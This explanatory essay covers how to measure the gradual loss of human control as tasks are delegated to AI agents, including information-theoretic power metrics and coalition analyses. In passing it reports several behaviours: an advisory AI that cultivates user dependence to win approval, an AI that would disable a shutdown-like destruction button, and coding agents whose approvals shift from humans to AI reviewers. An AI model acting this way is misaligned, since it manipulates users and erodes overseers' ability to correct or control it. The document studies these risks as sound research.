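# Measuring the gradual loss of human control as work is delegated to AI agents

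## What gradual loss of control means

In a gradual loss of control, people would lose their influence over what happens to them without any AI system seizing it. They would hand over one task or decision at a time, usually for a good reason, until they could no longer steer the work or take it back. Older AI risk scenarios describe a system suddenly overpowering the people in charge, which everyone would notice sooner or later. A gradual loss can look like ordinary progress throughout, so whether people notice it may depend on what they measure.

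Suppose a hospital's purchasing department brings in an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work with limited human direction. In the first year the agent drafts orders, and a buyer reads them and sends them off. The drafts are good, so in the second year the agent places orders itself below a spending limit, and the buyer gets a weekly summary. In the third year it also chooses the suppliers. Formally, the hospital has given nothing up, because each step is delegation, which means giving a task or decision to another party while keeping the authority to redirect it or take it back. If the hospital has lost control in practice, it is hard to say at which step.

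When the hospital lost control depends on what its staff still check and can do, as well as on which decisions they delegated. Choosing suppliers is the most important of these decisions, which suggests the loss came in the third year. But if the buyer had stopped reading the drafts by the first spring, the hospital lost some control in year one, though no organisation chart would show it. If the staff still check prices and deliveries in year three, know the rival suppliers, and could run the whole process by hand next week, it is hard to say what control the hospital has lost.

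### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of an entity, which may be a person, a firm or all of humanity, to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be certain to happen anyway, as the sunrise is, and success must not come down to luck, as it does in a lottery. Most writing on AI and control is instead about whether people can constrain the system or switch it off. Under the paper's definition, people don't have to command the AI directly to be in control, and they can lose control without an AI gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence have less control over their own work.

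On this account, an entity must meet four requirements to be in control. First, it must be able to set and change its goals. If the hospital decides after a shortage that it wants two suppliers for every critical drug, it must be able to make that the new goal of purchasing. Second, it needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. Third, it needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances it will meet. A heating system, for example, needs enough power for a blizzard, and it must also read the temperature often enough to respond in time. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. This requirement isn't met if a purchasing agent reaches its own target of the lowest unit price by letting the hospital's stocks run too low.

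Any one of these can fail while the other three still seem to work. The buyer who stops reading drafts has broken the sensing part of the loop, even though the orders go out as before. Variety is probably the easiest to misjudge because, according to Chin and colleagues, control depends on what a system will do rather than what it can do. If the hospital's procedures let a manager overrule the agent at any time but the manager would never dare to, the procedures add very little control.

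Control also comes in levels. In the hospital, sending today's order is an operational decision, choosing suppliers is a tactical one, and deciding what the hospital wants from its spending is a strategic one. Delegation ordinarily means giving up control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one, so a hospital director who has never placed an order can still have control. The reverse can also happen. A buyer who approves every order, but only from a list of suppliers that the agent compiled, still makes the operational decision but has lost the tactical one. The buyer may also lose, by year three, the same control that the director gains. The answer to the question about the hospital therefore depends on whose control is at stake and at what level.

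Disempowerment here means a lasting fall in people's control over outcomes that matter to them. Delegating a task counts as disempowerment only if people cared about the outcome and do not regain control over it.

### The argument that small losses add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main source of the claim that delegations like the hospital's could end in the disempowerment of humanity. People would no longer be able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or get richer while their say in economic decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. The relative form is milder but harder to detect, since growth figures would look excellent throughout.

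Their argument rests on four premises, and critics have pushed on all of them.

Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they depend on people for labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than anyone notices, because nobody has seen a society without it. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, where the government lives on oil or similar revenue, so it needs its citizens less and can ignore them more. A sceptic can reply that plenty of institutions already serve people badly, so there is not much to lose. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They claim only that some mechanisms now keep institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that AI would weaken them. That is enough for their argument, but without an agreed starting point, anyone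 measuring the change can learn its direction and not much about its size.

The next premise is that AI removes the dependence. History seems to favour critics of this premise, since people moved on to other work when machines took over weaving or arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues answer that calculators left people to judge which sums were worth doing, whereas AI can increasingly do the judging as well. If that continues across most cognitive work, people have no obvious next task to move to. The premise is a forecast about how much work AI will leave for people, and researchers can at least partly check it against economic statistics.

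The third premise is that a firm that foresees all this and keeps people in charge will lose out to its competitors. Rivals that let AI decide will act faster and at lower cost, and states face the same pressure from other states. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which brings the replacement closer. The natural way out is for all the rivals to accept the same limit, and loyal AI representatives might make such agreements easier to reach. One of the paper's co-authors took up this objection in an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. He argued that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. He pictured local polities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might start racing to commit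 themselves first and make a settlement impossible. He thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He said he was not certain which, and nobody seems to have good evidence either way.

The last premise is that losses of control in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. States regulate markets and culture influences governments, which might limit these losses, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these channels carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both law and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

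Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that holds them back, so society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do expect companies to use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public, and AI-run security forces to make protest harder. But these are mostly claims about later stages, and Jedlička seems to have the stronger argument about the early years, when people still hold most of the power. Some resistance is already visible. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But 77 percent were worried about electricity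 costs, and a fight over power bills may do little to keep people in charge of decisions.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a broader doubt about the conclusion. It offers a guess that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and it questions why people could not respond to the problems as they emerge. Perhaps they could, but only if somebody saw the problems while a response was still possible, and the most familiar figures, such as economic growth, would not show them.

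### Why heavy use is not the same as disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues against treating every handoff as a loss, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might increase people's effective control of their situation by making better decisions. The definition of control as achieving one's goals allows for this. A hospital whose agent never lets a critical drug run out gets what it wants more reliably than before. It remains in control as long as it can also change its goals and have purchasing change to match.

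David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has also objected that many proposed measures do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all of their code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many people will see it as a lot of valuable work done for them. Krueger thinks it is generally hard to find figures on AI adoption that clearly track disempowerment. He suggests reading them alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. Signs of rubber-stamping, where people approve a decision without examining it enough to catch an error, would be better evidence of disempowerment than the volume of use.

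This matters because volume is the easiest thing for companies to count. Two hospitals could have the same adoption rate, each sending 95 percent of their orders through an agent. But buyers at one might sample the orders, catch mistakes and switch suppliers when they dislike what they see, while buyers at the other just click "approve".

### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued in public over a similar distinction in November 2026. Early that month, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regarded yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes. A week later Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay in his own name about what he saw as a consensus in the industry. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision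 of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her report quoted Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defending human agency. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that year that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, though he had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases.

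Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI a "terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had mixed views on such tasks and thought some uses might need limits, especially AI that builds the next AI too autonomously. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" that month. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by the report.

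The dispute continued in December. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could fairly infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Mowshowitz also pointed out that AI systems already hold some decision-making power, including in his own coding session.

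Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, and his rivals could probably accept it, but it is hard for the people delegating the work to apply. The hospital's agent only ever completed tasks, yet by the third year it was deciding which companies the hospital did business with.

### Four criteria for a good indicator

Kulveit and colleagues propose some measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They concede that there are few outside reference points for judging these numbers. Four criteria help identify the useful measurements.

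1. A good indicator tracks control and not mere use. AI's share of corporate decisions fails here, because it would rise whether or not anyone was losing anything. Unsupervised spending does better, since it counts decisions that no person checked.
2. It moves early. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways in which sensing fails. The hospital's record of drug shortages would look fine until the day its one remaining supplier went under. The minutes that buyers spend on each draft might have fallen two years before.
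3. It separates a transfer to AI from a transfer between people. When the buyer loses discretion, it may have passed to the agent, to the director who sets the agent's rules or to the company that sells it. These call for different remedies, and anyone who thinks concentration of power the likelier danger will want to know which one is happening.
4. It stays informative once people are rewarded for improving it. If the hospital pays its buyers to overrule the agent on one order in twenty, they will overrule one order in twenty, and they will pick the ones that don't matter.

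Few measurements will do well on all four criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. The earliest signs tend to be small habits, such as time spent reading, which people can fake once someone starts measuring them. It is much harder to fake a drill in which staff switch off the agent and run purchasing by hand for a week. But a drill is expensive, and staff may have been out of practice for years before they fail one.

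## Measuring one person's control over outcomes

A person's potential control is the influence they could have on an outcome if they chose to use it, and their exercised control is the influence their choices actually have. A week without the agent would show what the hospital's staff could do if they had to, but on an ordinary day they may do almost none of it. Similarly, a buyer who has stopped reading drafts has lost exercised control even though she can still reject them. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify one person's control, and some of them would not detect the buyer's loss.

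One small decision is enough to compare them. Each month the hospital's purchasing manager tells the agent which of four suppliers should get the order for a drug, and the agent places the order. There are four possible outcomes, and she can bring one about only through the agent.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed a quantity from communication theory. They treated an organism's or robot's actions as a signal sent into the world and its later sensations as the signal that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that actions could pass on to later states. The unit is the bit, and one bit is a fully reliable choice between two outcomes. In symbols, with A for the action and S for the later state:

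Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions.

If the agent always obeys, the manager can bring about any of the four outcomes, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. If the agent offers her only two suppliers, she has 1 bit. If it offers all four but obeys only 70 percent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, her instruction no longer settles the outcome. Given her instruction, one supplier has a 70 percent chance and each of the others has a 10 percent chance, an uncertainty of about 1.36 bits. This leaves her with 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits of control.

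So an agent that disobeys three times in ten reduces her empowerment more than one that hides half the suppliers. This ranking is debatable, because if each supplier is equally likely to be her favourite, she gets her favourite 70 percent of the time from the disobedient agent and only 50 percent of the time from the one that hides suppliers.

Empowerment also depends on what the manager can see. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the options both available and visible to the organism. If her monthly report shows only whether the order went to one of two domestic suppliers or one of two foreign ones, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, even though the agent obeys perfectly.

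Suppose, finally, that the agent preselects a supplier and the manager always accepts. Her empowerment is still 2 bits because she could choose differently, but her actual choices convey zero bits because they never vary. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, treating empowerment as a property of the interface and noting that actual behavior may attain less.

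Zero exercised bits is a warning sign of rubber-stamping, but not proof. A manager who studies all four suppliers every month and rightly prefers the same one each time also scores zero, while one who picks at random scores the full 2 bits. This happens because the quantity measures variation in a person's actions, and someone who steadily pursues one goal shows none, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Telling the careful manager from the inattentive one requires finding out what each would do if the default were bad.

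### POWER

Empowerment takes no account of what anyone wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but their definition fits a person equally well. Draw a goal at random, in the form of a reward for each possible state of the world. Work out how well a perfect decision-maker could do at that goal from the present position. Repeat this for many goals and take the average. In symbols:

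POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V* is the highest total reward possible from s onwards, and E is the average over goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the person can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into a per-step figure.

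If each supplier's value to the manager is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of four averages 0.80, so that is her POWER with an obedient agent. With two suppliers, it is 0.67. With the agent that obeys 70 percent of the time and picks each of the other three suppliers 10 percent of the time, it is 0.68. The best supplier is worth 0.8 on average and the other three are worth 1.2 together, so 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.68. Someone with no choice would still get 0.50.

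POWER therefore scores the disobedient agent slightly higher than the short menu, while empowerment scores it much lower. Neither ranking is clearly wrong. A hospital that must know months ahead who will supply its insulin has reason to prefer the short menu.

POWER has two weaknesses. Turner and colleagues show that it is sensitive to the choice of goals. If every goal in the pool favours the default supplier, losing the other three suppliers does not lower the manager's POWER. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER also mixes control with luck. If all four suppliers improve by 0.1, the manager's POWER rises by 0.1 although she has no more control than before. Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment because it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, and they give an example in which the answer alternates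 between odd and even numbers of steps.

### Unlabelled buttons

David Krueger has suggested trying these formal notions as measures of disempowerment, but he warns that you are not much empowered if an AI hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do.

A small version of this remote might give the manager four unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably selects one supplier. Her empowerment would be 2 bits, because the channel from button to supplier is perfect whether or not she understands it. Requiring outcomes to be visible doesn't help, since she sees the result only after pressing. Her POWER would be 0.80, because the formula assumes she makes perfect decisions.

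Turner and colleagues fix this in an appendix by replacing the perfect decision-maker with the best plan the person knows about. A manager who presses buttons at random then has a POWER of 0.50, the same as someone with no choice, and her POWER rises to 0.80 as she learns what the buttons do. With only four suppliers, she could learn by trying them all, but trying every option would be unwise in the world at large.

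Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build the person's limits into the measure from the start. For each goal g that she might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that she would reach it given how she really behaves, including her habits, mistakes and beliefs about others. Her individual power is then:

W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

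The sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is larger than 1 so that reliable outcomes count for more than gambles, and the suggested value is 2. The manager's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with an obedient agent, 1 bit with two suppliers, and log₂ (4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.97 bits with 70 percent obedience. With unlabelled buttons, each C(g) is one quarter and her power is −2 bits, the lowest possible score with four outcomes. A score of zero means she can count on one particular outcome and no other, and a negative score means she can't count on even that.

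| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, perfect decisions | POWER, her actual behaviour | Heitzig and Potham's individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always obeys | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Agent offers two suppliers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Agent obeys 70 percent of the time | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Manager always accepts the default | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four unlabelled buttons | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −2 |

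The row for the default matters most for gradual loss. Empowerment and the standard version of POWER stay at their maximum as the manager gradually stops choosing, so they would change late. Individual power falls as she gets into the habit of accepting the default. If she accepts it half the time regardless of what she wants, and otherwise picks what she wants, her individual power is already down to 0.81 bits.

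Individual power can also fall when options are added. Suppose a person is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her power is highest with about six options. With a hundred, she would pick wrongly so often that her power would be below zero, even though her empowerment would be higher than with fewer options.

A remote control with every button mislabeled is worse than the one Krueger describes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine this case using a measure they call goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. When all the labels are swapped, each goal still leads to its own distinct result, so goal revelation is unchanged, but the person never gets what she wants. They prove that a high chance of attaining one's goals guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation,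 and that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation. Neither guarantee works in reverse, so high empowerment does not ensure that a person can get what she wants.

### Relying on an adviser

Oberman studies an AI that can only give advice, which sounds safe because people are free to ignore it. The central quantity is ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It grows with use and fades with disuse:

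ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If each message closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to full reliance and reliance doesn't fade, a manager who began by ignoring the adviser will follow it 63 percent of the time after a hundred messages.

The disempowerment index compares what the person could have attained alone, at the start, with what she can attain in the interaction as it now stands:

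Dis(t) = V(alone, at the start) − E[V(with the adviser, at time t)]

V is value judged by her initial goals. Oberman splits the index into three parts. Displacement is how much worse she would now do alone because the adviser's influence has changed the world. Channel loss is the further value she can no longer guarantee because some of her behaviour follows the advice, whatever it is. The third part is a credit for the good the adviser actually does, which the index subtracts from the other two.

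Suppose the manager, working alone, finds the right supplier in 60 percent of months. She now follows the adviser half the time, and it is right 90 percent of the time, so she succeeds in 75 percent of months. Counted per month, the index is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, a net gain. If the advice turned bad, however, her guarantee would be only 0.30. The channel loss is therefore 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, which is outweighed by a credit of 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Suppose some old supplier contracts then lapse on the adviser's recommendation, so that she would succeed alone in only 40 percent of months. Her success rate with the adviser falls to 65 percent, which is still better than her original 60. But displacement rises from zero to 0.20, and her guarantee falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

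An adviser may have an incentive to cause this. In Oberman's model, the adviser earns approval for each message, and people who rely on it more approve more readily. The adviser can then gain more approval overall by giving slightly less useful messages that build dependence, provided the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the approval lost at first. In one worked case, the best strategy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A single check at deployment can't put a useful limit on the eventual loss, because the conversation itself changes ε afterwards. This is a good reason to measure reliance repeatedly.

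### Changed goals and willing delegation

Suppose the adviser persuades the manager that only one supplier is worth considering. She now asks for it every month and gets it. Her empowerment is still 2 bits and her POWER is still 0.80. Her individual power is also 2 bits, provided she could get another supplier if she wanted one. None of these measures depends on her current goal, so none can show that someone else changed it.

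Oberman's index at least has a fixed standard, the person's goals before the adviser arrived. But the model assumes that she keeps pursuing those goals, and Oberman leaves changing goals to future work. If her goals did change, an auditor could still value her actual orders by her old goals and detect a loss. The same loss would appear, though, if the adviser had correctly told her that the other three suppliers falsify their safety tests. To tell persuasion from manipulation, the auditor would need a record of what she wanted and why, made before the adviser started, and some evidence of what changed her mind.

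The willing delegator is an easier case. She accepts every default because the agent chooses better than she does. She has 2 bits of potential control, measured by empowerment, but zero bits of exercised control, measured by the information in her actual choices. Her individual power could be anywhere between these two values, depending on whether she would step in if she wanted something else. The index is negative, which seems right because she is getting more of what she wants.

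The value a person can guarantee should be reported next to the index, as a separate number. Oberman describes a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The index is zero in this case, but the value she can guarantee has fallen by ε, and she could not resist if the adviser's behaviour changed.

The guarantee may be too low, because Oberman models a person who either follows the advice or does what she would have done without it. A manager who reads each recommendation and follows only the sensible ones does neither. Oberman shows that a person who can respond to the content of the advice can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, and possibly more.

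### What a workplace would have to record

Estimating empowerment requires observing what happens after each possible instruction, including the ones the manager never gives. If she always accepts the default, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent would obey the other three. The hospital would have to run trials, giving each instruction many times, ideally in test orders that the agent can't tell from real ones. This works only if four outcomes fairly summarize what can happen, everyone agrees how long to wait before checking, and the agent behaves the same way throughout, which a software update could change. It also takes many trials, because with only forty, a manager with no influence would appear to have close to 0.2 bits by chance.

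Exercised control is easier to estimate because it requires only the instructions people actually gave. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses text records to estimate how strongly an AI agent's actions are linked to later states, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The same method could work for managers, but their instructions can be linked to outcomes without influencing them. If news of a shortage leads both a manager and her agent to choose the same supplier, her instructions will match the outcome even if the agent ignores them.

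Measuring POWER or individual power also requires a list of goals. The hospital could ask its managers what they would want in a shortage, a recall or a budget cut, and then test whether they could get it. For individual power, the hospital would also need a model of how the managers would pursue those goals, and Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in such a model could lead to wishful thinking.

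For the adviser index, the hospital would need to know how well the manager did before the adviser arrived, how well she could do alone now, and how often she follows advice regardless of its quality. Her acceptance rate is a poor measure of the last of these, because she may accept advice that she agrees with. The hospital would learn more by asking her to write down her own choice first, or by occasionally planting a bad recommendation. It needs the early baseline because her unaided skill may fade. If the hospital later measures her success alone at 40 percent instead of 60, an index that uses the new figure will make the adviser look more beneficial. Oberman lists fading skill as a limitation of the model.

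The most practical proposal so far is probably a lower bound on goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive from two statistics in ordinary logs. One is p, the share of cases in which the person got what she was after. The other is q, the chance that a result would satisfy a randomly chosen goal from the list. The bound is:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the manager whose agent obeys 70 percent of the time, p is 0.7 and q is 0.25, so the bound is 0.64 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she always accepts the default but wants each of the four suppliers equally often, p equals q at 0.25 and the bound is zero. To calculate the bound, the hospital would only have to record which supplier she wanted before each order was placed and whether she got it.

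The bound relies on considerable simplifications. It assumes a fixed list of equally likely goals, which fails if the manager wants the same supplier eleven months out of twelve. It also assumes that she has one goal at a time and that everyone can see the results. The bound has to be read together with p, because a manager who never gets what she wants would still score 0.42 bits, since consistent failure is informative. And if the agent can work out her wishes from her email, p will be high even though she did nothing, so the bound will no longer measure her own influence.

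None of these measures would stay reliable for long if used as a target. A software vendor paid to raise empowerment could add settings that nobody needs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals and three steps. An interface with seven irrelevant switches scores 9 bits even though the person can't reach any of the goals, while one that lets the person reach any of them scores 3.7 bits. They recommend using their own bound only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement.

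### Adding up power across people

When the manager loses a bit, the director who writes the agent's rules may have gained one. Individual scores can show this if the hospital calculates them for both people, and a plain average would hide it. Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that gives most weight to those with least power:

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

The sum runs over people, and W is each person's individual power. ξ sets the aversion to inequality between people, and η discourages trading power now for power later. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. If the manager and the director have 1 bit each, the sum is 1. If the manager drops to zero and the director rises to 10 bits, the sum is 1.001. This is a worse aggregate, and no gain by the director could make up for the manager's loss.

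This protection fails if enough other people gain. Suppose the manager drops from 1 bit to 0, leaving no choice, while two other people each rise from 1 bit to some very large number. The sum falls from 1.5 to just over 1, so the aggregate improves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a closely related formula from a list of axioms and gives the general condition that a person's last bit is safe against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people. Protecting one person against the gains of a million would take a ξ of about 20.

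Heitzig and Potham designed the aggregate as a goal for AI systems to pursue, and so far it has been tested only on a small scale. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot on a grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated person could pass. It learned this in all five training runs, without being told where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people are still needed.

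In the simple cases Heitzig and Potham analyse, an AI pursuing this goal would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. The formula counts whatever people can do with the AI's help as their own power, so someone completely dependent on it can still score highly. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might at any time start acting randomly or even against human power, which would favour arrangements that people could manage without it. A hospital could correct for the same problem by calculating each person's score with and without the agent.

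The aggregate also leaves out the AI's own power, which Heitzig and Potham expect could grow faster than people's. It works poorly for joint decisions too, because it starts from what each person can attain separately. For example, if the manager and the director must both approve a new supplier, each can block the change but can't make it alone.

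## Measuring human weight in shared decisions

When a decision needs more than one person's agreement, as with the manager and the director, control belongs to combinations of people. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, call a group a decisive coalition if its agreement is enough to settle the matter. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use such coalitions to model how people could gradually lose collective control. They add AI systems to a group of decision-makers and track what happens to the coalitions.

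Three metrics have been proposed for measuring human weight in shared decisions: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. An organisation can reduce human control by taking people out of a decision, giving AI systems a say in it, or letting AI systems choose the options that people decide between. A small committee is enough to show which metrics respond to each of these changes.

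### A committee of five

Suppose the hospital has a drug committee of five people who decide by majority whether to switch suppliers. Any three of them can settle the matter, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to pick three people out of five.

If the hospital abolishes two seats because an agent now does most of the preparation, any two of the remaining three people can decide. The three minimal coalitions of two are still entirely human, so a record of who belongs to them would show no problem, even though there are fewer coalitions than before and each is smaller. Each remaining person has more say than before, so they have gained part of what their colleagues lost.

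If the hospital gives seats to AI systems instead, the pattern is reversed.

| AI seats out of five | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three, and only their membership changes. The first AI seat reduces the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four, even though people still hold four of the five votes. With two AI seats, people can decide without AI only if all three of them agree. With three, the AI systems can decide without any person. The number of all-AI coalitions is zero before that point and then rises quickly, and Moon and Boudreaux expect their metrics to help detect this sort of nonlinear acceleration.

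Real AI agents show why coalition size is misleading by itself. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, under 13 different settings. It lists 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and identifies the minimal coalition for each, meaning those who must take part in bringing it about. In one Codex mode, the AI assistant needs a person's approval for 279 of the 597 outcomes it can reach. In another mode, an AI reviewer approves the same 279. The smallest coalition averages 1.467 members in both modes, but in the second it never includes the person.

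Ranking Gemini CLI's modes by average coalition size gives an even stranger result. The default mode requires a person's confirmation for 473 of 552 outcomes and has an average coalition size of 1.857. Yolo mode requires confirmation for only seven, but adding an AI reviewer raises the average to 1.993. Judged by coalition size, Yolo mode with an AI reviewer would therefore provide better oversight than the default mode, even though far fewer outcomes require a person's confirmation.

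### When AI chooses the options

Now suppose all five committee members are human, but an AI agent draws up the shortlist of suppliers they vote on. A calculation based only on votes still gives the original answer of ten minimal coalitions of three people, even though no supplier can win unless the agent lists it. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw.

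One way to include the shortlist is to count the agent as a sixth player with a veto. A supplier is then chosen only if the agent lists it and at least three people vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the agent and three people.

The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, shows how unequal the players have become. A player's index is the number of combinations of the others' votes in which that player's own vote changes the result, divided by the sum of these numbers for all players. The agent's choice changes the result when at least three of the five people are in favour, which is true of 16 combinations. A person's vote changes the result when the agent has listed the supplier and exactly two of the other four people are in favour, which is true of 6. The sum is 16 + 5 × 6 = 46, so the agent has 16/46, or about 35 percent, of the voting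 power. Each person has 6/46, or about 13 percent, down from 20 percent before the agent was added.

The index combines two kinds of power that *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) treats separately, the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it. A hospital might therefore find the agent's 35 percent tolerable, since people together hold the other 65, and miss that each person has lost much of the power to initiate. In the all-human committee, 16 of the 32 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal and 16 fail. Each person could reverse 6 of the 16 that pass by withdrawing support and 6 of the 16 that fail by adding it, or 37.5 percent in both cases. With the agent, 16 of the 64 combinations pass and 48 fail. Each person can still block 6 of the 16 that pass, but can reverse only 6 of the 48 that fail, or 12.5 percent.

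The committee members have therefore kept all of their power to block action but lost two thirds of their power to get something done. The second power matters more for a gradual loss of control, because taking back a delegated task is itself a new action, which people who can only block things cannot take. The committee as a whole is also less able to act, because a quarter of the vote combinations now pass instead of half. Coleman's analysis of the United Nations Security Council found a much more severe case, in which the Council's original structure nearly immobilised it.

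Describing an agent's power as a veto can understate it. Suppose two committee members rank the suppliers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent shortlists two of the three, it can make any supplier win by leaving out the one that would beat it. The agent then decides the result, even though everyone votes freely and every vote is counted.

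It can also overstate the agent's power. If any committee member may add a supplier to the list, the agent formally has no veto. In practice, it may still have one if the members don't know the rival suppliers well enough to name any. The hospital could learn more about this by keeping the agent's full list of candidates alongside the shortlist and counting how often someone adds a name.

### The end state

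In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux thinks people might be unable to reverse this, partly because the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back.

If the single coalition in the end state has only one member, that member is what social choice theorists call a dictator, a voter whose preference always prevails; they would call a coalition of several members an oligarchy. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options must have a dictator if it meets a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem is about which voting rules are possible, and it gives no reason to expect that organisations will drift towards dictatorship as they adopt AI.

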